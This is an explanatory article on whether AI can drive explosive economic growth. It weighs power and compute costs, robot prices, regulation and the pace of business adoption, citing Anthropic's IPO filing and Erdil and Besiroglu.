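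Power also limits how long AI revenue can keep tripling each year. If AI companies earned $15 trillion in 2031 and spent 55 per cent of it on compute, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, they would pay for nearly 1,200 gigawatts at $7 billion each. That is about 11 times what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. Even if spending on compute fell to a fifth of revenue, they would need more than 400 gigawatts. To reach 10 per cent of world output by then, AI companies would have to earn far more from each gigawatt than Anthropic does now, even as competition pushed prices down.

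### Robots, rules and slow adoption

Physical work needs machines as well as compute. Erdil and Besiroglu say an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs about $100,000. Half a billion robots at that price would cost $50 trillion, more than the whole world invests in a year and a half. Mass production would probably make them much cheaper. But explosive growth requires the world's stock of machines and buildings to grow by roughly 30 per cent a year. The fastest precedent Erdil and Besiroglu offer is China, whose economy grew by about 10 per cent a year for long periods and 15 per cent at its peak.

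They find less reason to worry about land or energy. Cities and other built-up areas cover only 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use. An economy growing by 30 per cent a year would take 18 years to become 100 times as large, so these limits would allow a long period of explosive growth.

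Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation is unlikely to prevent it, because countries that restricted AI would give up enormous wealth and military power. From the 1780s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s.

However, governments could slow growth without banning AI. If the law requires a doctor to approve every treatment and a lawyer to sign every contract, those approvals become weak links that limit output. Businesses may impose similar rules on themselves. According to Franzen, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions legally bind the company using it, and that human reviewers may not be able to keep up.

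Companies are nevertheless buying AI quickly. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. They included more than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, and over 30 per cent of the Global 2000, a similar worldwide list, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). OpenAI has more than two million business customers, twice as many as a year earlier. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) adds that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each use, so it reflects actual use rather than unused subscriptions.

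These figures come from the sellers and measure spending, not results. A $100,000 payment is also small for a Fortune 500 company, less than the cost of employing one experienced American programmer. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey said AI raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but such reports are unreliable, and most of the world's workers use AI much less than the respondents do.

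Even a real productivity gain from AI would be hard to see in GDP so far. If AI saved a fifth of the time on the 5.7 per cent of tasks that people did with its help, it would free only 1.1 per cent of working time. Spread over two or three years, that gain would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in economic growth, so the lack of a visible effect is weak evidence for either side. If AI helped with half of all tasks and saved the same proportion of time, it would free 10 per cent of working time, which would almost certainly show up in the statistics. If use becomes that widespread and productivity still barely rises, the economists who emphasise weak links will have a much stronger case than their opponents.
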